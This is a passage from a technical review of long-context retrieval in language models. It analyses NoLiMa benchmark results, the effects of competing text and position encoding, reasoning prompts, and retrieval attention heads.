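The direct questions also complicate the causal-attention explanation. They use the same needles, in both orders, and Llama still answers 98.5% of them correctly at 32K. If half the needles are in the inverse order, it fails on at most 3% of those. So it can extract a name that follows the fact in the sentence, provided that a shared word has led it to that sentence. An induction head could do this easily, since it attends to what follows a match. If causal attention makes inverse needles harder, it must do so mainly when the match is weak.

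### The last 2,000 tokens

Needle tests usually give the needle's depth as a percentage of the text, so the same depth puts the needle farther from the question in a longer text. A needle at 50% depth is about 2,000 tokens from the question in a 4K text and about 16,000 tokens away in a 32K text. If accuracy is lower in the 32K text, the cause could be the distance or the total amount of text.

The distance could well matter, because most current models encode position in a way that makes the match between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. A model trained on few long-distance connections may handle them badly.

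Modarressi and colleagues removed this difference by placing the needle only within the last 2,000 tokens and measuring its position from the end. The needle is then equally far from the question at every context length, and only the amount of text before it changes. On two-hop questions, accuracy is still lower in longer texts, so distance alone doesn't explain the decline.

Position encoding alone therefore can't account for the fall, though it may contribute. Adjusting it as described in the last section raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4K by about 20 points, so it evidently affects performance on these questions. Badly encoded distant tokens might also draw attention away from a nearby needle.

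The simplest explanation for the remaining fall is that more tokens compete for the same total attention. When the model processes the needle, the attention heads that connect "Yuki" with the opera house have more earlier text to attend to. When it later processes the question, the extra text can draw attention away from the needle. The aligned test can't separate these two effects.

Removing text, by contrast, can raise scores. In *UNREAL*, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 1.0% on NoLiMa when it read all 128K tokens and 24.83% when it read only the passages that a selection step had kept. That step surely dropped some needles, so the benefit of a shorter text outweighed those losses.

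### Letting the model write before it answers

A model that can write before it answers can work around the missing keyword. For the Dresden question, it could start by listing landmarks in the city. Once it has written "Semper Opera House", its own text contains the needle's keyword, and it can find the needle by literal matching, as in a direct question. But it has to think of the right landmark, and Saxony has a great many.

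Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to explain its reasoning before answering, raised Llama's two-hop score at 32K from 25.9 to 34.3. That is a gain of about a third, but still far below the 98.5 Llama gets when the question contains the keyword. Banerjee and colleagues' version of the prompt, which follows NoLiMa's, allows only three sentences of explanation, which leaves little room to list landmarks.

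Asking for citations may work in a similar way. Banerjee and colleagues' reply format puts the line numbers before the answer, so the model has to commit to a place in the text before it gives a name. At lengths from 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained between 9 and 19 percentage points from this format, while GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing. The two prompts also differ in other ways, such as an instruction to answer "NA" when the text doesn't contain the answer, so the citations may not account for the whole gain.

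For models trained to reason at length, Modarressi and colleagues made a harder set, NoLiMa-Hard, from the ten question–needle pairs that had caused the most trouble in earlier tests. They published scores for o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B in early 2025. Modarressi and colleagues extended the table in June and July of that year:

| Model | Mode | Base score | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
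|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct answer | 98.3 | 55.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chain of thought | 97.1 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 10.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 99.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 49.4 | 20.7 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 99.9 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 60.1 | 31.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 98.8 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 99.9 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 61.1 | 38.5 |
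| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 96.0 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 54.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct answer | 87.5 | 47.2 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 89.5 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 99.1 | 73.9 | 63.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 99.6 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 11.7 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 100.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 58.5 |

The comparison between the Llama models is the most informative, because DeepSeek made R1-Distill by training Llama 3.3 70B on the output of its R1 reasoning model. At 16K, the original scores 16.7 with a direct answer and 31.8 with a chain of thought, while the retrained version reaches 49.4. Here, training the model to reason helped more than prompting it to. *LongBench Pro* (2026) reports the same pattern on a broader set of long-text tasks, where models trained to reason gained about 11 points from reasoning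 and ordinary models gained very little. However, Llama's scores are low partly because Modarressi and colleagues chose ten pairs that models including Llama had struggled with.

Reasoning does not make up for weak retrieval. All three reasoning models of early 2025 scored below GPT-4o at 32K, although GPT-4o answered directly. GPT-4.1, also without reasoning, beat the later o4-mini by almost 34 points.

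For the early scores, Modarressi and colleagues let those reasoning models generate at most 1,536 tokens, or about 1,000 words. That was enough in short texts, where all three scored close to 100. But a model that can't find the needle may reason for longer, and if it reaches the limit before giving a name, the test marks it wrong. This could explain some of the failures at 32K.

By July 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both reached about 58 at 32K, nearly twice o1's score. The extended table doesn't list a token limit for these runs, so part of the improvement may come from a higher limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 6 points higher at 32K with reasoning than without it.

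Studies of other long-text tasks suggest that a larger token allowance would help only up to a point. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark on finding patterns and tracking changes in long texts, varied the allowance from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Scores on simple recall tasks hardly changed. On the harder tasks, some models improved between 8,000 and 16,000. But even with 16,000 tokens, ten times what o1 had on NoLiMa-Hard, many models, especially Qwen models, ran out before giving an answer on some of these tasks.

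In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count needles in texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 groups of tests, apparently because the models looked up the needles one at a time. Accuracy still fell when a long text contained many needles, since each lookup can fail. A NoLiMa question requires only one successful lookup, but a model that reasons may need several attempts to generate the right landmark.

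No one appears to have run NoLiMa-Hard on a single model with several output limits. Such a test would need few resources, and if it also counted the replies that the limit cut off, it would show how many of o1's failures were failures to find the needle.

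## Later tests of length, competing text and finding the needle

When the question and the needle share no words, models do worse as texts get longer, and NoLiMa's control experiments leave at least three possible explanations. The length alone may hurt performance. The added text may contain passages that compete with the needle for attention. Or the model may find the needle but fail to use it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to distinguish these explanations, although most of their tasks differ from NoLiMa's in important ways.

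### Similarity by degrees

NoLiMa's questions either share a keyword with the needle or don't. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) replaced this yes-or-no distinction with a scale and tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if long contexts look unreliable, but it published its code, so anyone can rerun the tests.

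Chroma wrote one question for a haystack of Paul Graham's essays and another for a haystack of scientific papers, with eight alternative needles for each question. It measured how close each needle was to its question by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Averaged over five embedding models, the similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. Chroma tested each needle at 11 positions in haystacks of eight lengths.

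In short texts, the better models did well even on the needles least similar to the question. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell faster for less similar needles than for more similar ones. The question and the needle stayed the same at every length, so the less similar needles weren't simply too hard for these models.

This result agrees with NoLiMa's, but the test doesn't require outside knowledge. Recognizing that a "tip" is a piece of "advice" only requires knowing what the words mean. By Chroma's count, 72.4% of NoLiMa's question–needle pairs (42 of 58) require outside knowledge, such as geography, so NoLiMa tests knowledge and non-literal matching together.

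Embedding similarity is not the same as word overlap, but texts that share words usually have similar embeddings, so Chroma's high-similarity needles probably also shared more words with their questions. One of these needles begins "I think the best writing tip I received from my college classmate", and its question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle contains nine of the question's 12 words, a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.75. The faster decline with the other needles could come from fewer shared words, less similar meaning, or both. Separating the two would require needles with equal similarity scores but different numbers of shared words.

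Chroma also wrote four distractors for this question, which describe advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice that the writer no longer believes. Three of them share more words with the question than the needle does, and the last shares 11 of the question's 12 words. A single distractor lowered accuracy and all four lowered it further, especially in long texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. NoLiMa's distractor test had already shown that a false match can make a model miss a needle that shares no keyword with the question. Chroma's result shows the same effect for a needle that most models otherwise found easily.

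### How competitors drain a weak match

The earlier softmax examples added ordinary text or a single distractor. Adding many competitors shows how much the content of a text can matter at a fixed length. Suppose an attention head compares the question with one needle token and 1,000 other tokens. Most of the others score 0, but $k$ of them resemble what the question is asking for and score 6. If the needle token scores $s$, its share of the attention is

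$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + k\,e^{6} + (1000 - k)}$$

The text is equally long in every row of this table, and only the number of competitors changes:

| Competing tokens | Strong match ($s = 12$) | Weak match ($s = 7$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 52% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 100 | 80% | 3% |

With a hundred competitors, the strong match still gets most of the attention, while the weak match gets almost none. It would take about 32,000 tokens of ordinary text to reduce the weak match's share that much.

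In real documents the two effects occur together, because a longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the question. If competitors make up 1% of the text, going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens lowers the weak match from 18% to 0.7% and the strong one from 97% to 50%. A test that lengthens the haystack with more ordinary prose, as NoLiMa does, therefore can't separate the two effects.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, kept the text length fixed and varied the content around the needle. The needle is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the code for the river. The surrounding text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of more sentences about secret codes. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

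Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the most long-context tests, answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at 32K tokens. With competing sentences in texts of the same lengths, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% from 8K tokens upward.

That contrast is less informative than it looks. Liu drew the competing sentences' subjects at random from 51 nouns, so some of those sentences gave a different code for the river. At 32K tokens the text contained about 50 such rival codes on average, and no reader could have known which code was the intended answer. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens with at least one rival code, the models were right 25% to 52% of the time, which is roughly what they would get by finding all the codes for the river and choosing one at random.

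The fairer comparison is with contexts where every competing sentence was about something else, such as the secret code of another noun. Accuracy in those contexts was 97% to 100%, so these sentences did little harm despite having the needle's exact format, at least up to 2,048 tokens. Longer contexts always contained a rival code, so the experiment didn't test whether this holds at 32K.

Liu also measured attention, using the eight heads in each model that attended most to the needle in a short text. The needle's share of their attention fell from 51–77% to 17–31% when the text contained competing sentences. The logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost on the correct code, while the logarithm of the text's length explained at most 8%. But most of that variation came from the rival codes, and in contexts without them, attention explained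 only 2% to 10%. Liu didn't alter the attention to see whether accuracy changed, so the results show only a correlation.

The bigger limitation here is that the question repeats the word "river" from the needle. This is a strong match, like those in the left-hand column of the softmax table, and it should survive neutral text and similar sentences about other things. NoLiMa's direct questions gave the same result for a much larger model, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring 98.5% at 32K. Length therefore has little effect on accuracy when the question and the needle share a distinctive word, but Liu's experiment doesn't test its effect when they don't.

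*UNREAL* includes a test closer to that case. Its method splits a text into passages of about 140 tokens and ranks them by comparing the language model's own internal vectors for each passage and the question. The model then reads only the best-ranked passages. On NoLiMa, Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy rose at first as it read more passages, because the needle was more likely to be among them, but fell past a certain number.

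To see why, the researchers always included the passage with the needle and varied the other passages, which were either random or retrieved as relevant to the question. For the same number of passages, the retrieved ones lowered accuracy more than the random ones, and the gap widened as the number grew. Neither length nor a missing needle can explain this gap. Unlike Liu's rival codes, the retrieved passages presumably didn't make the question ambiguous, because NoLiMa's filters are meant to remove text that accidentally answers it. This is the best evidence so far that, when the needle shares no keywords with the question, text resembling the question lowers accuracy more than other text does.

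A needle also isn't always harder to find when the haystack resembles it in topic. Chroma put needles about writing and needles about search technology into two haystacks, one of Graham's essays and one of scientific papers. In the essays, models did better with the off-topic needles. In the papers, the needle's topic made hardly any difference, although the two sets of needles differed more in their similarity to that haystack. This is less puzzling on the softmax account, in which a passage competes with the needle by matching the question, whether or not it resembles the needle.

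Newer models still struggle with competing text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on lists of about 128,000 tokens. In one task, the model must find a run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The harder version adds eight decoys, each with a single pair of words swapped. The best models did well on several of the simple tasks, but scores dropped sharply with added difficulties such as decoys. The task involves checking many candidates rather than recalling a fact, so it is only loosely related to NoLiMa.

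### Finding the needle and using it

Two papers have titles that appear to contradict each other. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, by Banerjee and colleagues, adapts NoLiMa so that models have to cite the needle. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), reports large performance losses even when models can reproduce all the evidence.

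Part of the contradiction comes from two meanings of "retrieval". In the first title, it means that an external search engine selects passages for the model, whereas Du and colleagues mean that a language model finds a needle in a text it has already been given. On a set of questions about news articles, each requiring two to four facts, the search engine's ten best passages included at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. These figures don't measure retrieval in Du and colleagues' sense.

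The citation tests are more relevant because a model that cites the needle's line but gives the wrong name has found the evidence and failed to use it. Banerjee and colleagues report a joint score, which counts only correct answers with the right citation. On two-hop questions at a million characters, the correct answers were almost never lucky guesses. Gemini 3 Flash answered 15 of 16 questions correctly and cited the needle for all 15. GPT-5 cited it for 13 of its 14 correct answers and GPT-4.1 for 10 of 11.

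The joint score doesn't reveal the opposite case, a cited needle with a wrong answer. For the version with a helper sentence, comparing the citation rates given earlier with accuracy gives a rough idea of how common that is:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Cited the needle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 26.1 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 12 | 11.8 |

All three models cite the needle at nearly the same rate as they answer correctly, even the models that fail most of the time. If they often found the needle but failed to use it, the citation rate would be noticeably higher. The two rates could match by accident if trials with a citation but a wrong answer were offset by trials with a correct answer but no citation. That is unlikely to happen in all three models.

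On NoLiMa, then, models seem to fail mostly because they don't find the needle, rather than because they can't connect it to the question once they find it. Banerjee and colleagues also used Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a small model trained to judge how relevant a passage is to a question, to rank the passages that an embedding search returned. It ranked the one-hop needle first at every length up to a million characters. For two-hop questions at that length, the needle was always in its top 149 lines, compared with the top 920 for the embedding search alone. A reranker normally scores each passage separately, so no other passage competes for its attention. Under those conditions, even an 8-billion-parameter model can recognize the one-hop connection.

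Du and colleagues made the evidence as easy to find as they could. They took ordinary test problems and put the facts in one block at the very start, followed by filler and then the question. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and sums of three variables from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word and counted any deviation as a failure.

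With 30,000 tokens of Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering the same problems fell by 24.2%. On the variable sums, its accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by 8%.

Recitation is an entirely literal task that induction heads can do alone. When the model is asked to solve the problem instead, it may not attend enough to the same words. Perfect recitation shows that the model can retrieve the facts when told to, but not that it does so while solving the problem. In one case, though, the model restated that x2 equals x1 and that x1 is 100, correctly worked out that x2 is 100, and then said it didn't have the value of x2.

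To remove the distraction, Du and colleagues also replaced the essays with blank spaces, and later hid the filler from attention altogether while leaving the gap in the position numbers. Llama and Mistral 7B still did worse on every task, by at least 7.9 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. When the blank spaces came before the facts, so that the facts were right next to the question, Llama's performance fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%.

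Liu disputes that hiding tokens isolates the effect of length. In the secret-code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell 46 points when 32K tokens of neutral filler were hidden, but did not fall when the same filler was visible. The likely reason is that training never includes such large gaps. Blank spaces are also a poor test of length alone, because thousands in a row are an unusual input. On multiple-choice questions, the model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces.

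These objections weaken the claim that length alone is responsible, but they don't apply to the results with essays, where the filler was ordinary prose and the models could still recite the facts. Liu's visible-filler test on multiple-choice questions also went only to 4,096 tokens, while Du and colleagues found their largest losses at 30,000.

Larger models' scores fell less. GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task with 30,000 blank spaces, and Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on mathematics. Claude appears to have lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its results may be unreliable because its published scores for variable sums and programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. On NoLiMa, GPT-4o's score fell 30 points by 32K tokens. If blank spaces overstate the effect of length, as Liu's results suggest, then length accounts for only a small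 part of that fall.

Both papers can be right, because their tasks are difficult at different stages. In Du and colleagues' problems, the facts are easy to find, and the hard part is using them to solve the problem. On NoLiMa, finding the needle is the hard part, and the model then only has to copy a name. But finding the needle on NoLiMa also takes some reasoning, since a model can't pick out the sentence about the opera house without connecting it with Dresden. If long texts make models worse at reasoning in general, they could make this inference worse too, and the result would look like a failure to find the needle.

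The remedies also overlap, since both have the model write something before it answers. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from its recitation, without the long text. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its mathematics score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. This remedy requires the model to find the facts first, which is the step that fails on NoLiMa. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for up to three sentences of reasoning and a citation, two-hop accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points over citation alone, and one-hop accuracy by 2.2. The length of the text and the distance to the needle were unchanged, so a few sentences of a model's own writing can partly undo whatever harm length does.

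### Moving the needle closer

A third approach is to modify the model and see what improves. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* describes a method, QGPM, that makes the model treat the needle as closer to the question than it is.

RoPE is the usual way to encode position. The model divides each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate fast and others slowly. The score between two tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart is then

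$$\sum_m \left[a_m \cos(\omega_m \Delta) + b_m \sin(\omega_m \Delta)\right]$$

where $\omega_m$ is the speed of pair $m$, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ depend on the content of the two tokens. Once a pair has made a full turn, its contribution no longer changes consistently with distance. In a typical model with 64 pairs, about 53 still give a consistent signal at 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000. A distant needle has to match the question through fewer pairs.

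QGPM runs the model over the text twice. On the first pass, a few selected heads rank the sentences by how strongly the question attends to them. On the second, the method compresses the positions of the low-ranked sentences that come after the first relevant one, so that each of their tokens advances the position count by less than one. It does this only for the fast-rotating pairs, so the needle ends up closer to the question in those pairs but not in the slow ones. The method removes no text and doesn't change the model's weights.

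The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average NoLiMa score over lengths from 4K to 32K. In the second and third rows, a separate reranking model chose the passages. In the last row, the researchers marked the needle by hand and left the rest of QGPM unchanged.

| Condition | NoLiMa average |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28.5 |
| All passages, most relevant nearest the question | 39.9 |
| Only the five most relevant passages | 41.1 |
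| QGPM | 46.1 |
| QGPM with the needle marked by hand | 47.3 |

The three other models in the study also improved, by 9 to 17 points. Qwen2.5-7B did better with QGPM and the whole haystack than with only five passages, perhaps partly because the reranker sometimes left out the needle.

QGPM changes two things at once, so its gains can't be attributed to distance alone. It moves the needle closer, but it also gives neighbouring filler tokens almost the same position in the fast pairs, which blurs their order. The researchers suspect that this blur makes the distractors weaker. If so, some of the gain comes from reduced competition. Sorting the passages brings the needle closer without any blur and still gains 11 points, which suggests that distance does matter. However, Chroma found no notable difference between its 11 needle positions, and on NoLiMa accuracy fell with length even when the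 needle stayed within the last 2,000 tokens.

Even with the needle marked perfectly by hand, Qwen2.5-7B failed more than half the questions on average, and at 32K it scored about 35. So placing the right sentence nearby in positional terms isn't enough. The model may lack some of the background knowledge, or it may still fail to pick out the needle from the competing text that remains. The study doesn't report a base score, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

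Hand-marking added little up to 16K, where QGPM came within 2 points of it using only the model's own attention. At 32K the gap grew to 5.7 points, presumably because the heads QGPM used missed more needles. In the shorter texts, though, some heads in the unmodified model were already attending to the right sentence in many of the cases where the model answered wrongly. The researchers had chosen QGPM's heads for their ability to rank needles in other NoLiMa samples, so the same heads might do less well on other kinds of question.

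## Copy-paste retrieval heads

QGPM relies on a few attention heads that pick out the right sentence. In 2024, Wu and colleagues searched for heads that copy words from the needle into the answer, and called them retrieval heads. The idea that a small group of heads does most of a model's long-range lookup comes from their work. "Copy-paste retrieval heads" is a more exact name, because their method detects only copying.

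### Detecting a copy

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at every step each head spreads its attention over the earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues credit a head with copying a token if two conditions hold:

1. The token that the model generates also occurs in the needle.
2. The head's attention peaks inside the needle, on that same token.

Suppose the model has written "eat a" and the next word is "sandwich". A head gets credit if its attention peaks on "sandwich" in the needle, but not if it peaks on "Dolores", even though that word is in the same sentence.

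The retrieval score of a head $h$ is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copied during the reply. If the needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 9 of them, the head's score is 0.9.

Wu and colleagues tested each model about 600 times. They wrote three questions, each with its own needle and haystack, and ran them at 20 lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths. They checked by hand that the model couldn't answer from memory. A head's final score is its average over all the tests, and a head that scores at least 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

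The threshold is low, since a head passes if it copies one needle token in ten. But the scoring is strict in another way, because only the token with the most attention counts. A head that puts 40% of its attention on "sandwich" and 41% on the first token of the text gets no credit for "sandwich". Wu and colleagues report that the average scores stabilized after a few samples, so context length and needle depth seem to add little noise. But three needles can't show how the scores would change with other kinds of facts.

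### A small set of heads

Wu and colleagues tested models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5) with 6 to 34 billion parameters, as well as a mixture-of-experts model. Between 45% and 73% of the heads never copied anything, and another 25% to 52% scored above zero but below 0.1. Only 3% to 6% passed the 0.1 threshold, which would be 30 to 60 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B.

In every test, 12 retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B and 36 retrieval heads in Yi-6B copied at least one token. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

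Heads' scores in a base model had a correlation above 0.8 with their scores in models derived from it, so mostly the same heads do the copying after a model is trained further on longer texts or on conversations. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining. However, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Swapping heads 3 and 17 in a layer of Llama 2 7B, along with their weights, would not change what the model computes. Two families could therefore retrieve in the same way and still show almost no correlation, so the low figure is not evidence that they work differently.

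Wu and colleagues obtained causal evidence by masking the top retrieval heads. When they masked about 50 of them, roughly 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100 on needles that had not been used to find the heads.

They then tested Mistral 7B on more realistic tasks. In one, GPT-4 wrote questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, which Mistral couldn't have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported results. Masking random heads made no significant difference.

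The other tasks were exam questions, multi-hop questions and grade-school mathematics. Masking retrieval heads hardly affected Mistral's performance when it gave only the answer, but greatly reduced it when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The errors suggested that the model was missing facts in the question. This makes sense because a chain of reasoning has to keep referring back to the question.

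Wu and colleagues presume that the direct answers came from knowledge stored in the model. That is plausible for exam questions, but a mathematics problem contains its own numbers, which the model has to read. A 7-billion-parameter model probably gets few of these problems right without writing out the steps, so its accuracy may already have been too low for masking to reduce it much.

### Three kinds of error

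Wu and colleagues also looked at what the heads were doing when a model got the needle wrong. They describe three kinds of error:

| Error | What the model writes | What the retrieval heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete retrieval | Part of the needle | Miss some of its tokens |
| Hallucination | Something that isn't in the text | Mostly attend to the first token of the text |
| Wrong extraction | Something from an irrelevant passage | Copy from the wrong place |

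Answers typically became incomplete once masking had removed the heads with scores above 0.4, and hallucinations became common as it removed more. As with induction heads, a retrieval head's attention to the first token suggests that it found nothing to copy.

Wrong extraction happened even without masking. The heads were active and copied text successfully, but they attended to the wrong part of the haystack. Working copying heads are evidently not enough to find the needle, even when the question repeats the needle's words.

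### Copying is not finding

NoLiMa's needles still contain the answer, so a head that copies "Yuki" meets both of Wu and colleagues' conditions whether the question names the opera house (direct) or Dresden (one-hop). But at 32K tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scores 42 points lower on one-hop questions than on direct ones. That gap must arise before the copying, in whatever directs the heads' attention to the right sentence.

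The retrieval score records where a head's attention peaks but contains almost no information about why. One head might reach the needle by matching the word "Semper", while another uses information that earlier layers computed, and both would get the same score.

A head can also earn most of its score by continuing a copy that is already under way. The model has to use the question to find the start of a 10-token needle, but after that it can use each token it has just written to find the next, as an induction head does. A head that played no part in the initial search could therefore still score 0.9. Wu and colleagues distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads by saying that retrieval heads redirect information according to the context, but their score doesn't measure this difference.

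Masking can't separate finding from copying either. On NoLiMa, copying heads may not even be essential for the last step. When Gema and colleagues disabled 50 of them, Qwen3-8B kept most of its score, which fell from 0.401 to 0.292.

### What directs the attention

An older experiment suggests that a model encodes the request before it retrieves the answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) took two prompts, each with a short story and a question. They ran the model on a prompt that asked for the story's city and saved the vector at the last token, partway through the network. When they inserted this vector into the model's run on the other prompt, whose story was about Bob in Paris, the model answered "Paris". The vector evidently encoded the question "Which city?" rather than the first story's answer, and the later layers applied it to the new story.

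They repeated this with 18 open models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that included translation and code. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the altered model kept at least 70% of its normal probability for the right answer.

Some requests shared no keyword with the target passage. One story introduces its main character only with the words "I'm Christopher", and the question asks for the main character's name. A request can therefore match the role a word plays in a story. But the stories were short and offered few candidates, so a weak match would have been enough. The Dresden request is also harder, because either the request vector has to include something about the city's landmarks or the needle's vectors have to include the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

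The tokens around the answer help as well. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-8B copies a name from a prompt such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" When only a limited window of layers could read the name, windows in the first half of the network never worked. Most of the copying came from one group of layers just past the middle and another near the end.

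They then stopped all the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name, except at the position where the model produces its answer. The model often failed to copy the name, even though it was still available. Almost half the time, it gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for Orwell. On two of the five types of prompt, it often gave the wrong person or no name at all, and the late layers' attention to the correct name had dropped sharply. When the researchers restored that attention to its former level, the model almost always identified the right person.

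So information in neighbouring tokens can guide the copying layers to the name. These prompts were only a sentence or two long, and their questions often repeated words from the prompt, so even an easy literal lookup depended on other parts of the network.

A third study changed how much room each head has for matching. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained small models from scratch with heads of different widths. The table gives average RULER scores for models with 0.6 billion parameters, over lengths from 4K to 256K tokens:

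| Query and key width | Value width | RULER average |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 512 | 31.3 |
| 512 | 128 | 37.8 |
| 512 | 512 | 41.2 |

Widening only the queries and keys, which determine where a head reads, gained more than 6 points, while widening only the values gained nothing. This suggests that on RULER, choosing the right position limits these models more than carrying the information back does. The result is tentative because each score averages three training runs that differed by several points, and the number of heads also varied between designs. Most RULER questions share words with the needle, so choosing a position probably limits models even more on NoLiMa, which minimizes that overlap.

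Tokui and colleagues also repeated the long-context training with all the attention matrices frozen. The models with the widest heads still gained 7.4 points over a baseline without that training, while those with the narrowest heads gained nothing. Unfreezing the matrices added only about 2 points for either group. Most of the wide-headed models' improvement therefore came from changes elsewhere in the network, which altered the vectors the heads received.

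### Heads that read and heads that copy

If finding and copying are separate steps, different heads might perform them. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) present some evidence for this in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, although the paper is mainly about artificial training data. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then scored every head on each task.

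Two of the tasks are question answering, one with a single relevant paragraph and one with three facts to combine. In both, the model can copy the answer from the text. In the third task, the model gets a key point and has to give the numbers of the two documents that support it. Those documents may paraphrase the key point heavily. For this task, Zhao and colleagues calculated two scores, one for copying the document numbers and one for how often a head attended to the supporting passages.

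They compared the scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the same heads score highly in the same proportions:

| Scores compared | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-fact answers and three-fact answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Single-fact answers and document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Three-fact answers and document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Single-fact answers and supporting passages | 0.15 | 0.26 |
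| Three-fact answers and supporting passages | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Document numbers and supporting passages | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The last row is the most informative because both scores come from the same task. The heads that attend to a paraphrase of the key point are almost entirely different from those that copy the document's number.

The two scores use different formulas, which may exaggerate the contrast. A head gets full credit for a supporting passage if it picks out any part of the passage, but it gets credit for copying token by token. Zhao and colleagues also didn't mask the passage-reading heads separately, so these heads may attend to the right passage without contributing to the answer.

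*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) cites this study as evidence that copy-paste heads generalize poorly across domains. The first row of the table doesn't fit that summary well. Copy-paste heads carry over from single-fact to three-fact questions. The similarity falls when the output changes from words to document numbers, and nearly disappears when the score no longer measures copying.

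Zhao and colleagues' main experiment shows that a model can have the right retrieval heads and still answer poorly. Llama 3 scored 0.48 on real single-fact questions after training on an artificial dictionary-lookup task, against 0.82 after training on real questions. The researchers then transferred the activations of 71 retrieval heads that both versions shared from the better version to the worse one, which raised its score to 0.73. Transferring the activations of 71 randomly chosen heads raised it only to 0.50.

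The weaker model already had the right heads, but they functioned differently. Zhao and colleagues suggest this was possibly because its earlier layers passed them different information. The effect wasn't consistent, though. With another artificial dataset, the random heads helped more than the shared retrieval heads (0.70 against 0.51), and on three-fact questions the transfer sometimes lowered the score.

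### Do the heads form a fixed set?

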